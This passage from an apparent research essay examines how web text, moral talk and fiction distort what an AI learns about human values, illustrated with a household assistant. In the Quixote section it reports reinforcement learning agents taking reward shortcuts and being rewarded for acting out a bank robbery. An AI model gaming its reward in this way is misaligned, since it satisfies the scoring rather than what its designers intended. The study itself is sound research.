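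The datasets that developers build may lean further towards English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that, among datasets on Hugging Face, English-only ones made up 57.4% of the volume and Chinese ones 1.0%. However, only about a tenth of the datasets are labelled with a language, so these figures could be fairly inaccurate.

Common Crawl has tried to broaden its coverage by asking volunteers for addresses of pages in other languages. It adds these addresses to the list from which its crawler starts. By Common Crawl's count, 67 people have contributed more than 4,700 addresses since October 2024. The crawler can find many more pages from each address, but only if people have written them.

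A developer also needs software to recognise the language of a page. Common Crawl (2026) describes CommonLID, a test of such software on hand-labelled lines of web text in 109 language varieties. The best of eight popular systems had an F1 score of 60, where 100 would mean no missed or mislabelled lines. If the software gets a page's language wrong, the page may end up in the wrong training set or in none.

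### What quality filters keep

Crawled text includes a lot of spam and boilerplate, so developers filter it for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined one widely used filter and argued that every definition of quality contains a language ideology, a set of beliefs about whose way of writing is good. The paper concludes that the behaviour of language systems is consistent with training data that favours writing by a narrow, powerful part of society.

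Researchers can check a filter for bias by finding out who wrote the pages it removes. *AboutMe* (2024) does this using website owners' descriptions of themselves, and compares how several filters treat pages whose owners write about subjects such as law, yoga or fashion. Other audits look at the finished datasets. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) cites work by Dodge and colleagues on how these datasets are skewed towards certain sources and groups of people.

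More recent work shows that filters respond to style as well as content. Common Crawl reports an experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter meant to keep educational pages. When researchers reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, the filter changed its decision on about 7% of them. In a web-sized collection, 7% is a lot of text, and people who have never learned to write like an encyclopedia are the most likely to have their writing excluded because of its style.

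A filter can also err in favour of languages other than English. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that the DCLM filter gave non-English sites a much higher median score than English ones, while FineWeb-Edu scored the two about equally. The paper attributes DCLM's high scores to language, so they aren't evidence that the non-English sites were better. A designer therefore can't assume that every filter worsens the imbalance between languages.

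### Missing people and missing views

These gaps distort a value prior only if the people missing from the text want different things from the people who wrote it. Parents who never post probably want their children to be healthy just as much as parents who do, so their absence doesn't affect what the machine learns about that. But the two groups may disagree about whether a grown child should pay for a parent's care, and on that question the missing parents could distort the prior.

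Let a group make up a share p of the population and a share t of the text, and let m be the proportion of its members who hold some view. If each group's text reflects its members' views accurately, the text overstates the view by

Σ (t − p) × m

where the sum runs over all the groups. With only two groups, A and B, this becomes

(t_A − p_A) × (m_A − m_B)

The first factor measures how over-represented group A is, and the second measures how far the groups disagree. If either factor is zero, the error is zero.

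Suppose that A writes 80% of the text but makes up 40% of the population, while B writes 20% of the text and makes up 60% of the population. Per head, A writes six times as much as B. Now suppose that 70% of families in A would be glad if the household assistant gave part of their income to charity, but only 30% of families in B would. The text suggests that approval stands at

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

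whereas in the population it is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The assistant initially estimates that most families would approve, although most would not. If approval were 46% in both groups, the same imbalance in the text would do no harm.

Giving B's text enough weight to match B's share of the population would lower the assistant's estimate to 46%. That would be right for the population as a whole, but too high for a family in B, where the figure is 30%, and too low for a family in A. An assistant that kept separate estimates for the two groups could start from a better one once it had some idea which group the family resembled. A learner that keeps only the average can't do this, even if its sample of the population is perfect.

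Even people who are well represented in web text can leave a view they hold unwritten, such as the family's duty to the grandmother, and adding more writers like them would not help.

### Comparing models with surveys

Researchers find out whose views a model has picked up by giving it questions from opinion surveys and comparing its answers with people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from American polls on subjects ranging from abortion to automation, and compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. For example, if 70% of a group agreed with a statement and a model gave "agree" a probability of 40%, the two would be 30 points apart on that question.

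Santurkar and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between the models' opinions and those of the groups, about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The mismatch remained when they prompted the models to answer like a particular group. The models poorly reflected the opinions of widowed people and people aged 65 and over, among others. A shortage of older writers on the web could explain part of this, but the comparison alone can't show where an answer came from. Some of the models had also been trained on human feedback, and several of those leaned to the left, so the text they were first trained on was not the only possible cause.

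*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) made a similar comparison across countries on six dimensions of culture. The models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of nearly every scale, and quite unlike the survey results. Matching the language to the culture usually helped.

Over-representation alone would not produce this pattern. If the models had simply learned the values of the people who write most of the web, their answers should cluster around those people's views, which need not be in the middle. The models may instead have been avoiding a commitment, like the ones Mahajan and colleagues found gave so many neutral answers to written dilemmas. Or the answers may not have expressed any stable view.

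Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's survey answers depend on something in the model and not on how the researcher set up the test. Surveys can reveal a model's cultural values only if this assumption, which they call stability, holds. They also tested whether a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations and need routine robustness checks.

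The form of a question can mislead researchers. A model might have no view about charity but pick whichever option comes first 70% of the time. It would then seem to agree 70% of the time when "agree" comes first, much like the families in group A, and 30% of the time when "disagree" comes first, like group B. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which makes the model look moderate. A researcher can't infer from any of these results what people want, or which people the model learned from.

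This objection is strongest against claims that a model holds the views of one particular group. To support such a claim, a researcher would have to ask each question in many forms and show that the model's answers vary less across those forms than the groups' answers differ from each other. If reordering the options shifts the model's answers by 40 points and the groups are only 10 points apart, the model could match either group just because of the order used. The objection is a much weaker defense of using models as stand-ins for the public, because a value learner has even less reason to replace a survey with a model's answers if they change with the order of the options.

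Results on one issue may not extend to another, and this matters more for the household assistant. A model might match a family's views on abortion and automation and still be wrong about how much they owe a grandmother. A designer would have to test the model on questions about family money, with families like the ones it will serve.

Counts of people, pages and languages don't depend on any questionnaire, so the objection doesn't apply to them. There is also evidence that these counts affect what models learn. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl (a correlation of 0.86), though newer models are narrowing the gap. This suggests that an assistant would understand a Tamil family's objections less well than a German family's,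 even if it started with the same beliefs about both. It doesn't show that the models hold the opinions of German or Japanese speakers, because the test measured translation skill rather than values.

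## Moral talk written for an audience

Most people who write on the web know that others will read them, and on moral subjects readers judge the writer along with the argument. Moral talk is performative when a person adjusts its content or strength to how they want an audience to see them. A learner that takes such talk at face value can overestimate how much people care about a principle. It can also overestimate how much people agree with each other, or how hostile they are to each other.

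### Moral grandstanding

Suppose a woman posts on a neighbourhood page that everybody with a decent income should give part of it to charity. If she mostly wants her neighbours to think well of her, she is engaged in moral grandstanding. The philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2020), in *Moralising to Impress*, define this as "the use of moral talk for self-promotion". On their account, as Hill and Garner explain in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, the grandstander has a recognition desire, a wish that others see her as morally respectable, and she joins a public moral discussion to satisfy it. The test is whether she would be disappointed to learn that the post had done nothing for her reputation.

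A grandstander need not be lying, since she may believe every word, and the words may be true. She need not be a hypocrite either, because she may meet the standard she demands of others. A woman who urges her neighbours to give may well give away a tenth of her own income. Grandstanding differs from sincere moral argument in its motive. Someone who only wanted her neighbours to give would be content if they gave and forgot who had persuaded them. Most people who argue in public probably want both to persuade others and to get some credit for it.

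Grandstanding depends on motive, so two people can post the same sentence and only one of them be grandstanding. In *Moral Grandstanding and Norms of Moral Discourse*, Flowerree and Satta (2024) argue that people generally cannot reliably recognise it. This makes grandstanding hard to filter out, because a filter trained on human labels would learn from unreliable guesses.

A value learner needs to account for how far the audience changed what the woman wrote, but it doesn't strictly need her motive. Hill and Garner describe typical forms of grandstanding, including piling on (seconding a judgement that others have already made), ramping up (replacing it with a more extreme one) and trumping up (condemning something blameless). Ramping up distorts an estimate of people's values most directly. Suppose ten neighbours each give 2% of their income and privately think that is about right. The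 first writes that people should give 2%, and each later writer asks for one percentage point more than the one before. The tenth asks for 11%, and the average over the thread is 6.5%.

A review of Tosi and Warmke's *Grandstanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who want respect may want a more egalitarian kind of recognition, rather than to outdo their neighbours. Ten neighbours like that might all repeat the figure the first one gave. The average would be right if the first neighbour happened to be typical, but a learner would count one opinion as ten.

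### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied a related behaviour that he called preference falsification, in which people report a preference they don't have to avoid damaging their reputation. Hill and Garner's example is someone who publicly supports a speech code but privately abhors it. Unlike a grandstander, who may be candid, a person who falsifies a preference always misreports it, and often wants only to be left alone.

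Researchers measure this by comparing what people say when asked directly with what they reveal when their individual answers are hidden. In a list experiment, for example, respondents see a list of things and say how many make them angry, without saying which. Half of them get the same list with one sensitive item added. If people with the shorter list average 1.8 items and people with the longer list average 2.2, about 40% of people are angry about the added item.

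Hill and Garner cite two American studies that used indirect questions. In one, 30.4% of respondents hid their opposition to affirmative action. In the other, 31% hid a wish to restrict immigration. The gap between open and indirect answers was widest among liberals, 26% of whom said openly that they wanted to restrict immigration, compared with 71% when asked indirectly. Hill and Garner infer that liberals conform more than conservatives do. But on both subjects, people hid an answer that liberals in particular might expect their friends to dislike, so the pattern could reverse on a question where conservatives feel the same pressure. The respondents were also talking to researchers, and the rates may be higher or lower when people talk to their neighbours.

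Falsification and silence together can turn a minority into an apparent consensus. Take 100 families, of whom 40 would be glad to have part of their income go to charity and 60 would not. All 40 write in favour of giving. Of the 60, suppose 30 write nothing, 15 write in favour because they don't want to look mean, and 15 write against. A learner that counts the posts finds 55 in favour and 15 against:

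55 / (55 + 15) ≈ 79%

The true figure is 40%.

### How common the motive is

In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire about the motive to grandstand and tested it in six studies. Six of its ten items concern prestige, the wish to inspire others and win their respect. The other four concern dominance, the wish to shame or silence opponents. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a sample of 2,000 people matched to the American population, the average was 4.61 for prestige and 2.45 for dominance, so on average people agreed slightly with the prestige items and disagreed with the dominance items.

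Nobody can calculate from these averages what share of people grandstand, let alone what share of posts are grandstanding. The prestige score may overstate grandstanding, because a sincere person can easily agree with its items. One item expresses the hope that one's beliefs will make other people want to share them, which anybody who argues in good faith must have. The highest-scoring item, at 4.98, was about wanting to be on the right side of history. The dominance score probably understates grandstanding, because few people will admit that they share their beliefs to make others feel ashamed. Grubbs and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on people's willingness to report an unattractive tendency, and they call for studies of actual posts.

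People nearer either end of the political spectrum scored higher on prestige, which suggests that a designer should worry more about their posts. The relationship was weak, with political position accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores, and there was no consistent difference between left and right.

### Outrage on social media

Moral outrage is a mixture of anger and disgust at something that a person sees as a moral violation. It seems to travel well. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites an analysis by Brady and others of a large collection of social media messages, in which moral-emotional language increased the spread of political messages, mostly among people who already shared an ideology. A modest advantage of this kind can change the mix considerably. If 10% of the posts about a charity are outraged and people share those three times as often as the rest, then outraged posts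 make up

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

of the copies in circulation. A developer who removes duplicates from the training text would undo the copying, but the replies would remain, and so would the posts of people who had noticed what gets shared.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, cite earlier findings that social feedback on platforms, such as likes, rewards outrage and so teaches users to express more of it over time. Some users may come to express more outrage than they feel.

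Their own experiments compared the outrage readers see in a post with the outrage its author felt. In 2020 they used software to find tweets about contentious American politics that expressed high or low levels of outrage. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they messaged its author to ask, on a seven-point scale, how outraged and how happy the author had felt while writing it. Other people, all partisan users of social media, later read the tweets without the authors' names and rated the same two feelings. In the first round, with 133 authors and 110 readers, readers rated the authors' outrage 0.59 points higher than the authors had. In two further rounds the differences were 0.58 and 0.62 points. Ratings of happiness did not reliably differ in any round, so readers weren't exaggerating every emotion.

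The authors' own reports may also be inaccurate. Someone who has just posted something furious may tell researchers they were only annoyed, which would produce the same gap. The gap could also come from authors who write more angrily than they feel, readers who see too much anger in plain words, or both. Readers who used social media more often to learn about politics overestimated anger more (a correlation of about 0.2), which is some evidence that readers contribute to the gap.

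A gap of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale is not large for any one tweet, but it runs in the same direction each time, so reading more tweets doesn't remove it, and it affects people's picture of whole groups. Brady and colleagues built two simulated newsfeeds from tweets whose writers had reported equal outrage. One feed contained tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate badly, and the other contained tweets they judged more accurately. Among 600 participants, those who saw the first feed thought the network as a whole was more outraged. In a further experiment, tweets of the overestimated kind also led people to believe the network was more extreme, more hostile to its political opponents and more accepting of outrage.

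A language model could learn this error both from the original posts, some of which sound angrier than their writers were, and from commentary in which other people describe those writers as furious. If developers then paid people to label posts for anger, perhaps to build a system that detects it, the labellers could make the same error as the readers in Brady and colleagues' study.

In a 2024 review, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel compared the overall effect to a funhouse mirror. They argue that the norms people see online are often more extreme than the norms people follow offline, and that this leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group hold false beliefs about the group's norms. The mistake can sustain itself, because families who think all their neighbours approve of giving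 have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and their silence makes the approval look unanimous to the next family.

Some online hostility is real. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey across many countries, found that the same status-driven people are hostile both online and face to face. A learner that treated all angry posts as performance would misjudge these people, but it would also be wrong to generalize from them to the quieter majority.

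### Moral events in daily life

Asking people about moral matters at moments they didn't choose can show what posts leave out. Hofmann and colleagues (2014) prompted adults on their phones several times a day and asked whether they had recently done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. People reported good acts about as often as bad ones. They had no reason to publish most of these events, so the events will rarely appear in the data of a machine trained only on what people publish.

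The acts people read about online also differ from those they see around them. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review of moral psychology online, argues that people's moral instincts suited small, close-knit societies, and that algorithms, endless newsfeeds and outrageous content can easily exploit them. The acts that reach someone online have often been shared many times, and people probably share shocking ones more readily. If so, the reactions recorded in web text are responses to an unusual set of cases. Someone who denounces a stranger's cruelty online may shrug off a brother's forgetfulness, and a household assistant will deal mostly with minor lapses like the brother's.

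### Both errors in the household

The assistant's first error is to conclude that families like this one care a great deal about giving. It draws that conclusion from thousands of threads like the one in which ten neighbours talked each other up from 2% to 11%. The family may care somewhat, as the neighbours do, and still regret the gift.

The second error affects what the assistant does about its uncertainty. If nearly everybody appears to agree about giving, asking the family seems like a waste of their time. Suppose one parent then writes to the other, "I'm sick of these charity appeals." An assistant that has learned to read anger from social media may mistake mild irritation for fury, decide that the parents are quarrelling about charity, and avoid the subject to keep the peace. Whether it expects agreement or a fight, it doesn't ask the family the easy question that would have corrected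 it.

### What a learner would lose by ignoring moral talk

Still, a learner shouldn't discard public moral talk. The philosopher Neil Levy argues, in an essay first published in *Aeon*, that signalling virtue (his term for what grandstanders do) may be a core function of moral discourse. Cooperation is risky, especially among strangers, so people need to know who will follow the rules. Fasting and tithing show commitment because they would be a waste for anybody who didn't believe in them. Levy suggests that Quaker merchants trusted one another partly for this reason, and that moral claims partly serve the same purpose in more secular societies.

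Levy also answers the charge that people who signal their virtue don't mean what they say. In an experiment by Jillian Jordan and David Rand, participants reported less outrage at a moral violation when they had a better way to signal their virtue, which suggests that the outrage was partly a signal. Levy concludes that they really felt it, because the experiment was anonymous and nobody could have credited them with it. The outrage a machine learns from is therefore more sincere than a cynic would expect, but even anonymous text can be shaped by an imagined audience.

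Levy grants that some signallers are frauds, like the hoverflies that imitate wasps. But imitation only works where there are enough real wasps to make birds cautious, and he thinks most people who signal virtue probably have some. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the real wasps need not be a majority. If their sting is bad enough, birds may avoid all striped insects even where most are harmless. His best examples of honest signals also demand a lot from the signaller, and they come from groups small enough to keep track of their members. A post praising charity takes almost no effort, and most of its readers will never find out whether its author gives.

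Levy also argues, in Hill and Garner's restatement, that moral talk is evidence because confident testimony from many people usually is. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get the same total, and you get a different one, you should suspect your own. Hill and Garner reply that this holds only if the friends did the sum separately. They have in mind the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns people who judge independently and are each right more often than not. With 101 such people, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Hill and Garner point to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judging the length of lines were wrong about 1% of the time alone but 37% of the time after hearing several others agree on a wrong answer. Later research found that people conformed as much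 when the group wouldn't learn their answers, so many had presumably changed their minds rather than just being polite.

This reply is a good one if the question is whether a moral claim is true, but copying does much less harm when a value learner is estimating a community's norms. If everybody on the neighbourhood page praises giving because everybody else does, their posts are poor evidence of what each family wants but good evidence of what the neighbourhood will praise and blame. Fanciullo and Hill draw a similar distinction in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, where they argue that virtue signalling supports public moral discourse only insofar as it is a case of the more general practice of norm signalling. A learner that kept separate estimates of the norm and the family's own preference could use the posts fully for the first and cautiously for the second.

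Cautiously is still more than nothing. Of the 100 families in the earlier example, all 40 who would be glad of the gift wrote in favour of it, as did 15 of the 60 who would not, or a quarter. A glad family is therefore four times as likely as a reluctant one to write a favourable post. If a learner knew these rates and came across a favourable post by a particular family, it should raise its estimate for that family from 40% to

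40 / (40 + 15) ≈ 73%

A learner that ignored the post would stay at 40%, and one that took it at face value would go to 100%. The posts don't reveal the rates, so somebody has to estimate them from another source, such as the indirect questions used in research on immigration.

The norm is also worth knowing for its own sake. Suppose the household assistant has asked about the gift and the family has said no. A school fundraiser then writes to ask for a donation and lists the parents who have already given. An assistant that had ignored all the moral talk in its training text might reply, truthfully, that the family would rather keep its money. One that had learned what neighbours say about people who don't give would know to word the refusal more gently and not to copy the other parents on the reply.

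## Fiction as evidence of what people value

A post praising charity on a neighbourhood page may be exaggerated, but it is still a claim about what its writer thinks, unlike most sentences in a novel. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Scrooge turns away two men collecting for the poor, then promises a large sum after ghosts visit him overnight. These events didn't happen, so they are no evidence of how often misers reform. Scrooge's contempt for the poor wasn't Dickens's, so a learner can't count it as a Victorian opinion against charity. Dickens also had a reason to choose a miser, who would interest readers more than a clerk who gave the same modest sum every year.

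A machine that treats fiction as a factual account can be wrong about how often events happen, how they turn out, and how people feel about them.

### How stories differ from life

Murder is far more common in novels than in life. Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk (2019), in *Why people die in novels*, studied 744 long summaries of twentieth-century American novels and found that the novels vastly exaggerated the odds of dying in a given year, especially by homicide. Television can exaggerate even more. Lystad and Brown (2018), in *Death is certain, the time is not*, followed 330 important characters through seven seasons of *Game of Thrones*. By the end, 186 of them had died, 63% of those by assault. Heroism and betrayal are harder to count, but writers have the same reason to include them. An assistant that learned about carers from thrillers might suspect a grandmother's carer of being after her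 money.

Removing novels from the training text wouldn't solve this problem. In a word count by Morin and colleagues, novels for adults used no more words for violent death than private letters did.

Factual writing has a similar bias, because people rarely mention what everybody already knows. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme suggest that writers try to tell readers new and interesting things, and that the bias varies by genre. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models corrected some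 of the bias. The models could better estimate how plausible common but unmentioned actions are, but tended to overestimate the plausibility of very rare ones.

Stories also tend to end more neatly than life, though the evidence for this is thinner. *This is the End*, a study of popular films, found that deaths tend to come at the end of the story, where they give meaning to what the character did before. In life, a death is rarely the end for the people left behind. Moral tales are often neater still. In the legend of George Washington and the cherry tree, the boy confesses to chopping down the tree and his father praises his honesty.

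Neat endings can mislead a learner that is right about everything people want. Suppose the household assistant is considering whether to give $25 to a stranger. In the stories it has read, half of such strangers later turn out to be rich and repay the giver with $100. Counting only the money, the gift is worth

0.5 × $100 − $25 = $25

If one real stranger in fifty does this, the gift is worth

0.02 × $100 − $25 = −$23

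The assistant has the wrong sign because it is wrong about strangers, and it would eventually see from the family's accounts that the money doesn't come back.

Errors about attitudes are harder to detect because people's choices can seem to confirm them. A family that buys a crime novel every month likes reading about murder, and may say it loves a good murder, but doesn't want anyone to be killed. Fiction can also change how people judge a character. In a randomised trial reported in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, people watched a filmed interview with a man who had done something seriously wrong. Those who believed it was fiction were more willing to identify and sympathise with him, though they didn't necessarily approve of what he had done. A fan's affectionate post about a fictional thief is therefore weak evidence of how the fan would treat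 a real one.

### The case for learning from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists who worked together at the Georgia Institute of Technology, consider fiction one of the best sources from which a machine could learn values. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, they propose that it do so by reading stories. Riedl (2016) adds in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, but it does have the collected fiction of many cultures. Its characters act out their culture's values in situations from eating at a restaurant to saving the world.

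Part of the argument is that the most useful norms are tacit. People seldom write down that a shopper should wait in line and pay. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* gives the example of a robot that is sent to buy milk and might decide to steal it because that is the quickest way out of the shop. A story about an ordinary errand would show the robot what people expect. Stories can also report a character's thoughts, which an observer of real behaviour can't see. For example, a reader might learn that a character slipped money into a neighbour's coat because she didn't want to embarrass him.

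Riedl anticipates the objection about frequency and concedes that any story interesting enough to tell is an outlier, and that writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. A news report of a bank robbery describes what made it unusual, so a machine might never learn what most robberies have in common. But if a story presents an event as unexpected, a reader can infer what normally happens. A novel about a son who robs his mother shocks people because they expect sons not to. Children's books also describe routine events, such as a visit to the doctor, because children don't yet know the routine.

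The objection about attitudes also has a possible answer, which is to learn from a story's moral instead of its events. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and other language models to extract the lessons that stories convey. *A Christmas Carol* contains a lot of miserliness, but few readers would take that as its lesson, so learning from morals improves on counting what characters do. However, a moral is what an author chose to teach an audience. Like a public post in favour of charity, it is better evidence of what people praise than of what a particular family wants. An assistant that had perfectly learned the moral of *A Christmas Carol* would be more inclined to make the gift that this family would regret.

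### What a machine learned from stories about a robbery

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested Quixote, a system that turns stories into rewards for a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can). They used 60 short stories in which crowd workers described, in simple sentences, how they thought a bank robbery would go. Asking for typical accounts avoided much of the bias towards unusual events.

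Quixote grouped sentences that described the same event and worked out the orders in which events could happen. It then matched the events to the 97 actions available in a simulated bank. It gave up to 2 points for an action that moved the plot forward, depending on how closely the action matched the story, and deducted 1 point for any other action.

Without the stories, the agent found shortcuts. When Harrison and Riedl rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded it for getting John out with the money, he walked in, emptied the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. With the stories, the characters acted out a recognisable robbery. The result depended on how well Quixote matched sentences to actions. With the loosest matching, Quixote rewarded John for showing Sally his gun at many points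 where the stories described something else, such as John seeing her.

Harrison and Riedl wanted believable characters for games, and by that standard Quixote worked. But the agent earned points for robbing the bank, which is an obvious problem if the system is used to learn values. Quixote learned how people expect a situation to unfold, and this is a guide to good conduct only if the people in the stories behave well. Somebody has to choose such stories or mark which characters to imitate.

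### Norms from a children's comic

In *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels the behaviour as good or bad. *Learning Norms from Stories* took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained several classifiers on half of the sentences to tell Gallant's behaviour from Goofus's. The other half were used for testing. The best classifier, built on a language model called BERT, was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% before it was trained on the comic. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The classifier had therefore learned this comic's standards better than people who had not studied them, but this does not show that it was a better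 judge of conduct.

In a harder test, the classifiers had to judge other stories without further training. On plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, the best one scored 74.1%. Judging from its other scores, about 74% of the test sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that answer would have done equally well. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.34. On summaries of science fiction, the best classifier scored 73.1%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 62%. Some of what the classifiers learned did transfer, but less than accuracy alone would suggest.

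These were also fairly easy cases, because the researchers kept only sentences on which all or nearly all of five labellers agreed. That left 555 of the 900 plot ideas and 445 of the 800 science fiction events. The researchers also asked the labellers whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but surprising behaviour isn't always wrong. For example, a large gift to a stranger would surprise most people.

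With some labelled examples from each new source, accuracy rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction. (A later paper by the same team gives 83% and 85% as the scores without further training, which doesn't match the original results.)

In that later paper, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl used the classifier to guide agents through three text-based worlds. The agents earned rewards for a task and had chances to behave well or badly. In one world, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route was shorter. In another, a post office clerk earned rewards for stamping forms and lost the reward for one form each time it helped somebody.

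Two of the agents multiplied their task reward by a score from the classifier. A third left the reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the available actions before choosing one. An agent with no classifier favoured the superhero's violent route. The two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the re-ranking agent took it more often than not. In the post office, however, the multiplied rewards didn't make up for what the agents lost by helping, and they helped almost nobody. The re-ranking agent helped much more, but its task score was only about 40% of the best the researchers observed.

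These results show that norms learned from stories can change what an agent does in situations the stories never described, but also that such norms can be fragile. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. With one set of descriptions, the superhero mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had ranked some of them in the wrong order. It rated shooting the robbers as slightly more acceptable, on average, than prompting them to surrender, and it rated walking south as worse than beating the informant. Nahian and colleagues caution that the comic reflects Western norms and that nobody should use models tested in this way in real settings. According to the National Academies, Riedl has said that different cultures will need different agents, which raises the question of who decides which stories each agent learns from.

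The comic is also of limited use to the household when two good actions conflict. Gallant would give to charity and save for his grandmother's care. A classifier that judges one sentence at a time would probably approve of both, but the family can't afford both. In slides from 2024, Harrison listed "Black and White Morality" as a problem with a model trained on comics. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) also trains models to identify which social principle an action follows or breaks. This could help the assistant recognize that generosity and family duty are both involved, though it would still need to learn which matters more to this family.

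### Fiction in a mixed training set

Web text doesn't come with labels like the comic's, and it mixes stories with everything else. Counting how much of it is fiction is difficult. A count of books would include cookery books and miss fan fiction, film summaries and invented anecdotes that people post as true. The overall share can also understate fiction's influence on a particular question. Suppose that fiction makes up 5% of a training set, and that 2% of its passages show somebody deciding whether to help a stranger, compared with 0.1% of other passages. Fiction then supplies

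(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 51%

of the passages about that decision.

How much harm this does depends on whether the model applies what it learns from fiction to real people. The comic experiments can't settle this, because all of the classifier's examples of good and bad conduct came from one comic. A controlled test would train two copies of a model on the same new stories about strangers who repay gifts, presented as fiction to one copy and as news to the other. A third copy wouldn't see the stories. All three would then predict how often real strangers repay gifts and decide whether to give a stranger a gift on a family's behalf.

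If the copy that had read the stories as fiction answered like the one that hadn't seen them, it would have kept them apart. If it answered like the copy that had read them as news, the label would have made no difference. The decision matters as well as the prediction, since a model might recognise a novel, and even predict correctly that strangers seldom repay gifts, but still act as its favourite characters would. (Stories about AI add a further risk, because a model might take a fictional machine as an example of how it should behave.)

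Completely separating fiction from the rest of what a model learns would be the wrong goal, because the model would lose the tacit norms that Riedl and Harrison hope to extract from stories. After reading *A Christmas Carol*, a model should better understand why people admire generosity, but it should not change its estimate of how often misers reform.

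## Can a learner that predicts text well correct for its biases?

Most of the learners described so far take text at face value, like the one that counts posts in favour of charity, but a language model doesn't have to. It can predict a neighbourhood thread better if it has learned that people praise charity more warmly when their neighbours are reading. A model that has learned this about people might also be able to estimate how much to discount the praise.

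### The argument that prediction corrects bias

The argument has four steps:

1. To predict text well, a model must work out who is writing, to whom and why, because a grandmother, a fundraiser and a politician write differently about the same subject.
2. The web contains plenty of text in which people drop their public manner or mock other people's, including anonymous confessions, satire about hypocrites and the published research on hypothetical bias.
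3. A model that predicts all this text well must therefore represent the difference between what people say to an audience and what they want.
4. A model that represents this difference can allow for it when it estimates what people want.

Such text clearly exists, and the argument doesn't require confessions to be common. A model needs only enough of them to learn the pattern, just as a reader who has seen a few spoof adverts can recognise the next one. The argument gets stronger as models improve, because a better predictor should have learned more of these distinctions. If the argument is sound, a designer who wants a less biased value prior should mainly try to build a better predictor.

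### Evidence that models infer their authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text involves modelling its authors. On his account, a person's beliefs and desires shape an intention to communicate, and that intention produces the words. A model is given only the words, but it can predict the later ones better if it infers the beliefs and desires behind the earlier ones. For example, someone who starts a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs.

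Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed a set of statements A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Partway through an article, a simple classifier identified the kind of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that internal state to its average for articles by A authors, the model produced A statements 89% of the time.

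He also describes an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the model turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

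These results support the first step of the argument, but both concern properties that show throughout a text. A reviewer who hates a pair of trousers says so, and the unit tracked the attitude that reviewers meant to convey. But a neighbour who praises charity without meaning it tries to write what a sincere neighbour would. If she succeeds, representing her insincerity won't help the model predict her post. It could help only if she later reveals that she is insincere, or if other text shows which kind of person tends to write such posts. Andreas himself says that the experiments show only narrow slices of belief and desire, not a general ability to represent them.

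### Models that answer as somebody else

If a model can infer an author from a text, a designer might describe an author and ask the model to answer as that person. When researchers use such answers in place of a survey, they call it silicon sampling. The household assistant could ask a language model to answer as a parent of two with a modest income and an ailing mother, and use the reply as its prior.

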